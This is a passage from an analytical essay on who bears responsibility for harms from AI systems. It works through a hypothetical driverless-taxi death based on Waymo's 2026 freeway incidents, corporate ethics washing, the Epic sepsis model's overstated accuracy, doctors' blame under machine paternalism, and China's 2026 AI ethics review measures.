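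Luo and Li distinguish three stages in the moral development of AI. Weak AI follows rules that people have written, and people bear all the responsibility. Strong AI, which they think is starting to appear, shares responsibility with people as a partner. Superintelligent AI would be a quasi-subject and might no longer fit human ethics at all. They see an early sign of this last stage in Hangzhou's traffic system, which continually adjusts the lights to the flow of cars. They concede, though, that such systems are still far from real moral subjects.

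Their best argument, which follows the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, is that technology affects what people notice and do. The argument applies however intelligent the machine is. With Tesla's driver-assistance system Autopilot, for example, the law requires the driver to watch the road throughout, but the name suggests otherwise, and drivers become less alert as they get used to the system. It is therefore too simple to say that the company supplied a neutral tool and the driver misused it.

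This is a good reason to ask more of Tesla, but it is hard to see why it makes Autopilot responsible for anything. A badly placed road sign also affects what drivers notice, but nobody holds the sign responsible for a crash. Luo and Li conclude that AI matters morally because it mediates human action, not because it resembles a human subject, so the term "quasi-subject" adds little. They also describe responsibility as spread across a network of people and technology, which could easily encourage the organised irresponsibility that Du fears. Their practical recommendations are safer. They ask designers to assess how a product will change behaviour, users to stay critical and governments to audit systems, all of which people can do.

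### A driverless taxi in a construction zone

An imagined collision, based on events in California in November 2026, shows more clearly where these views disagree. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), three driverless Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone on 5 November, and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended its freeway rides everywhere. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and that there was no collision. The department had seen similar incidents in May, and Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) adds that they recurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps.

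Suppose a different company designs a driverless system and runs its own taxis. Some of the taxis enter construction zones. The company changes the software, tests the change only in simulation and reports that the problem is solved. A state agency lets the taxis back onto freeways without checking. A month later, one of them drives into a construction zone and kills a worker. The passenger in the back seat has no way to steer or brake.

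In a second version, the taxis have never entered a construction zone before. The company has tested them thoroughly around roadworks, and the agency has reviewed the tests. The car misreads an odd combination of cones and reflected light, and the worker dies.

Du has not discussed this case, so the column for him in the table applies his categories and the argument about unreasonable release.

| | Du's categories | Cambridge chapter | Kiener |
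|---|---|---|---|
| Company, first version | To blame for putting the taxis back too soon | Candidate for punishment | Must answer, and blame may follow |
| Company, second version | Not to blame, but may owe an explanation | Candidate for punishment | Must answer, without blame |
| Agency, first version | To blame for not checking | Candidate for punishment | Must answer, and blame may follow |
| Passenger, either version | Not to blame | Candidate for punishment | Owes at most a brief answer |

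On all three views, the company is responsible in the first version. It is both designer and operator, so it can't blame a separate operator for misusing its design. It knew about the problem, could have kept the taxis on city streets, and killed someone in the way it should have expected from the earlier incidents.

The company might reply that its taxis are safer than human drivers. There is evidence of this for Waymo, which by its own count had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, although its researchers had to make laborious adjustments to compare reports of driverless crashes with reports of human ones. A good overall record is a strong reason to allow driverless taxis, but it doesn't excuse sending them back into a situation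 they have repeatedly handled badly, since the company could have avoided that situation and kept nearly all of the benefit.

The views differ most over the passenger. The Cambridge chapter regards the occupant of a self-driving car as one of the most obvious culprits, because the occupant knows that such cars can hit people and freely decides to use one. This may refer to an owner, but the same conditions fit someone who hails a self-driving taxi. They also fit a passenger in an ordinary taxi, since everyone knows that human drivers hit people too. Kiener assumes that everyone who uses AI has some obligation to guard against accidents, so the passenger might have to explain to the family that nobody in the back seat could have prevented this one. Du counts users as responsible, but this passenger neglected no duty. The company is also a user, in a more important sense, because it decides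 where the taxis go.

In the second version, the company could still be punished under the Cambridge chapter's account, because hitting a person is a foreseeable kind of accident even if the cause was new. That seems harsh on a company that did everything anyone could reasonably ask. Kiener would not blame the company but would require it to explain the death to the worker's family, which is more sensible. Du could say the same only if bearing responsibility includes a duty to answer for harm that was nobody's fault, and his call to divide up responsibility doesn't settle whether it does.

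## What makes responsibility hard to enforce in companies and hospitals?

In the imagined taxi case, the company announced that it had solved a problem after testing its solution only in simulation, and the agency believed the claim. A duty to prevent harm achieves little if outsiders can't tell whether a company has done what it promised. Yang Jin and Du Yanyong address this difficulty in their 2025 paper on ethics washing.

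### How a company can look responsible without being so

Yang and Du take the idea from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who modelled it on greenwashing, where companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. As Yang and Du describe it, a product raises an ethical problem, the company responds with something that doesn't solve it, and it then uses misleading information to make the response look like a solution. They conclude that the motive is hypocritical and the result false. One of their examples is a video company whose executives publicly supported climate policy while its algorithm recommended a lot of climate misinformation.

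Yang and Du think this is easier to hide than greenwashing. Almost everyone agrees that the environment needs protection, but experts have proposed many competing sets of AI principles, and a company can choose whichever best fits what it already does. The maker of the robot dog could adopt a strict privacy code and advertise it widely without testing how the dog moves around children.

The paper divides the people involved into four groups with different motives:

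| Group | Role | Motives |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of products, both managers and employees | Build the product and see that it meets ethical standards | Meeting the standards while keeping costs down and profits up |
| Producers of ethical principles, such as institutions, scholars and company experts | Propose the standards | Doing their job, and gaining money and reputation |
| Consumers | Buy and use the product | Protecting their safety, privacy and other rights |
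| Public managers | Supervise products and services | Keeping public order, though some may use their powers for private gain |

Yang and Du argue that consumers and public managers help cause ethics washing. Both groups doubt that ethical principles work and fear AI, so they demand strong assurances. A company under this pressure doesn't know whether expensive safeguards would succeed, and an impressive statement costs less. This explains the market for false assurances but doesn't justify blaming the people who believe them.

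False assurances can last because most people have to take the maker's word. The maker knows how it built and tested the product, while consumers and regulators see mostly what it chooses to show them. Checking is also expensive, so a family can't hire engineers to test a robot dog, and even a government agency can examine only some of the products on sale.

To reduce the first advantage, Yang and Du want makers to disclose how they design and test their products for ethical problems, as far as trade secrets allow. They expect ethics reviews to give regulators more information, and they ask universities and public bodies to educate consumers. To reduce the second advantage, they want public bodies to help consumers gather evidence and pursue complaints. They also want the law to set out in technical detail how companies must test products and make faults traceable. They want third parties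 to help supervise, in case companies and officials are too close.

Third-party supervision is probably the most useful of these remedies, because disclosure doesn't help much if nobody can afford to repeat the tests. Public education seems the least useful for this problem. A parent who has studied AI ethics still can't find out how a toy behaves after three weeks of learning.

Yang and Du also want ethicists to have more influence. They point out that only four of the 52 experts who drafted the European Commission's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI were ethicists. The drafters removed the "red lines" in an earlier version, which included bans on lethal autonomous weapons and on scoring citizens. But the motives Yang and Du describe include scholars' desire for money and reputation, and they cite Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google after a dispute over a research paper. More ethicists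 would help only if the companies they judge can't reward or dismiss them.

The definition is also a problem because, if ethics washing requires hypocrisy, an accuser has to prove what the company's managers were thinking. Yet a company can mislead its customers while sincerely believing its own figures, as may have happened with a program that Lv and Du discuss in their paper on medical AI.

### A sepsis program that missed two cases in three

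Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 the American company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted. It calculates a patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of their 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, yet it raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about 840 involved sepsis. It also gave little help with the patients who most needed it, raising alerts in only 183 sepsis cases where staff had not given antibiotics in time.

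Epic had reported much better results. Such models are often judged by the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, which would be 50% for guessing. Epic reported 76% to 83%, and the Michigan researchers found 63%. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore partly learned to recognise cases that clinicians had already recognised. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients.

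By Yang and Du's definition, this was ethics washing only if Epic meant to mislead, and Singh did not accuse it of that. The hospitals still relied on a program that performed well below the published figures. Enforcement depends more on whether outsiders can check a company's claim than on whether the company is sincere.

Lv and Du use the example to show that people may trust a machine too much, and they attribute much of the difficulty with medical AI to its opaque inner workings. That explanation doesn't fit this program well. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe the original version as a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk. Such models are among the easier ones to interpret. Doctors knew too little about this one mainly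 because Epic owned it and many hospitals installed such tools without testing them on their own patients. Matthias's worry about unreadable neural networks is therefore less relevant here than Yang and Du's point that makers know things others don't.

Epic released a second version in 2022. The 2026 study tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found it better than the first at every site, with scores of 82% to 92% on the same measure. False alarms remained common. When the researchers set the alert level so that the model caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The right alert level ranged from a score of 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a patient with a score of 30 might set off an alert in the first but not the second. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four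 years after the Michigan study.

### Do doctors get the blame without the control?

Lv Yujing and Du mainly discuss paternalism by machines, which occurs when AI decides with little or no input from doctor or patient. A program can do this without forbidding anything, by ranking the possible treatments and presenting one as the best, which a busy doctor then accepts. To the patient, the recommendation seems to have the authority of both doctor and machine. Lv and Du think such paternalism can be justified in an emergency, or when a patient can't decide, as long as people can still refuse.

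The arrangement also gives doctors and patients new duties. Doctors used to make the main decisions, but in Lv and Du's view they now act as a link between the program and the patient. They have to check its advice for errors and explain it, including how uncertain it is, in language the patient understands. Patients with a chronic illness may have to monitor themselves with wearable devices and act on the readings, which was once mainly the work of doctors and nurses. This can improve their health, but it also makes them easier to blame if they get worse.

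Lv and Du's example of unfairness is a program for diagnosing melanoma, a skin cancer. Researchers in Heidelberg trained it on more than 100,000 labelled images of white people's skin, so it may be less accurate for everyone else. If a hospital used it and missed a cancer on darker skin, the mistake could involve the people who collected the images, the developers, the hospital that bought the program and the doctor who relied on it. Lv and Du see a responsibility gap in such cases. The view that the AI itself can't answer for the injustice is easy to defend here, though Lv and Du don't argue for it at length. The program can't tell the patient why the images were so one-sided or decide to collect better ones.

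But the injustice may be easier to trace to individuals than they suggest. Someone chose the images, and someone decided to use the program on patients the images didn't represent. With good records and the clear division of duties that Du called for in 2017, the patient could at least find out who made those decisions.

Lv and Du propose that AI advice should support the doctor's decision and never settle it. They want doctors to learn how the algorithms work, avoid trusting them too much and, if a program performs well, take its advice into account and explain it to patients. But they also say that medical staff may be unable to understand or explain why a program gave its advice, so doctors often can't do the checking that these remedies require.

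About seven in eight of the patients the sepsis program flagged did not have sepsis, so a doctor who examined all of them would spend much of the day on false alarms. If the hospital leaves no time for this, it is unfair to put all the blame on a doctor who ignores a correct alert. Missed cases are a bigger problem, because the doctor has no alert to review. The doctor should still look for the ordinary signs of sepsis and may be at fault for overlooking them, but can hardly be blamed for failing to correct advice the program never gave.

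More training wouldn't change this much. A doctor could understand logistic regression perfectly and still not know that the model missed two cases in three. Someone had to compare its scores with the records of thousands of patients to find that out, which hospitals can do but individual doctors usually can't. Hospital managers also decide whether to buy the program, when it should raise an alert and how much time staff have to respond. So it is fair to hold doctors responsible for their own examinations and for what they tell patients, but the hospital should answer for whether the program is worth their attention, and the maker for its claims about the program's accuracy.

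For this reason, Lv and Du's most promising remedy is their proposal to re-check AI outputs. They want outside tests and expert judgement to correct biased results, with checks continuing as medical practice changes. They don't say who should do the work. A large university hospital can manage it, but a small one may face the same costs that prevent consumers from checking a company's claims.

They also point to a better design in another sepsis program, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System. It doesn't interrupt staff with pop-ups or phone calls, and it lets them decide whether and how to respond. This gives doctors more control over their work but also makes alerts easier to overlook.

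Lv and Du say patients should also have more control. They want patients to give explicit consent before AI helps with a decision, and to be able to withdraw or overrule any recommendation. This suits a program that recommends a treatment, but is harder to apply to one that scores everyone in the hospital every 15 minutes. Patients may not know that the program exists, and those who opt out could miss a useful warning.

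Doctors also have reason to want clearer rules. In China Science Daily's *AI与伦理* (2026), the medical historian Zhang Daqing says that doctors' trust in AI depends partly on who is responsible when an AI-assisted diagnosis is wrong, and on whether the hospital shares the risk. He reports that medical staff in China know a lot about medical AI and expect a lot from it, but use it little. Using it little makes sense if they expect to be blamed for its mistakes.

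### What China's rules on ethics review require

China's rules place the main duty on organisations. In October 2025, the Xinmin Evening News article described draft measures that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had released with other government bodies that August. The final version, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (trial measures for the ethics review of AI and related services), is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect when issued. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the ministry announced it on 3 April. The measures set no penalties of their own, but violators can face penalties under laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress.

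The final text leaves organisations in charge of ethics review for their own AI work. This forward-looking duty doesn't by itself make an organisation answerable for every harm its AI later causes.

A change in the rule on records matters for Du's view. The draft, in the English translation of MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025), called for logs to identify who was responsible when something went wrong. The final text still asks reviewers to check for logs that make the whole process traceable, but it no longer mentions finding the responsible person, and it drops "strengthening accountability" from its list of principles. The change may not mean much, since the rule on logs is still under the heading of traceable responsibility. But a log alone doesn't settle who should answer for a harm, and the draft was more explicit that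 people should find out.

The measures otherwise have much in common with Du and his co-authors' recommendations. Reviewers must ask whether users can control and intervene in a system, which resembles Lv and Du's demand that people be able to overrule it. Reviewers must also follow up approved projects, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or stop them. These similarities are not evidence that Du influenced the measures. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces the measures to general rules on ethics review from 2023, and the journal received Yang and Du's paper only in March 2024.

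Yang and Du note that many technology companies have set up ethics committees, but that little is known about how these work and people fear some are just for show. To prevent this, the measures require a committee to have its own staff and funds and to work independently. Organisations must also send the government a yearly report on the committee's work. But the measures don't require committees to publish their decisions, so regulators will learn more than consumers. The quality of reviewers is another weakness. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, told China Science Daily that the ability of ethics committees varies widely between institutions.

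Some projects need a second review by outside experts. Geopolitechs' translation of the list of these projects includes highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks. A program that only advises doctors might not count as highly autonomous, even if doctors nearly always follow its advice. Lv and Du's paper suggests that this would be a mistake, because a program can in effect make the decision while the doctor formally remains in charge. Reviewers would do better to ask how often doctors are likely to depart from the advice, and whether they will have the time and information to do so.

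The measures also mainly cover research and development, so it is unclear how far they apply to a hospital that buys a finished program and uses it in everyday care. A national guideline on AI medical imaging, which Beijing Daily reported in August 2026, covers developing algorithms, testing them and moving them into clinical use, but it is also a guideline for research. The Epic model's weaknesses became known only after hospitals had used it for some time.

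It is too early to know how well the measures work. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that a pilot programme would start in regions that already had national pilot zones for AI. In August, the ministry said it was organising ethics reviews in several cities, according to Beijing News. A useful test would be a death from sepsis that a hospital's program had failed to predict. The family might learn from the logs what score the program gave and when, but the measures don't specify whether the doctor, the hospital or the maker would have to explain why nobody acted.
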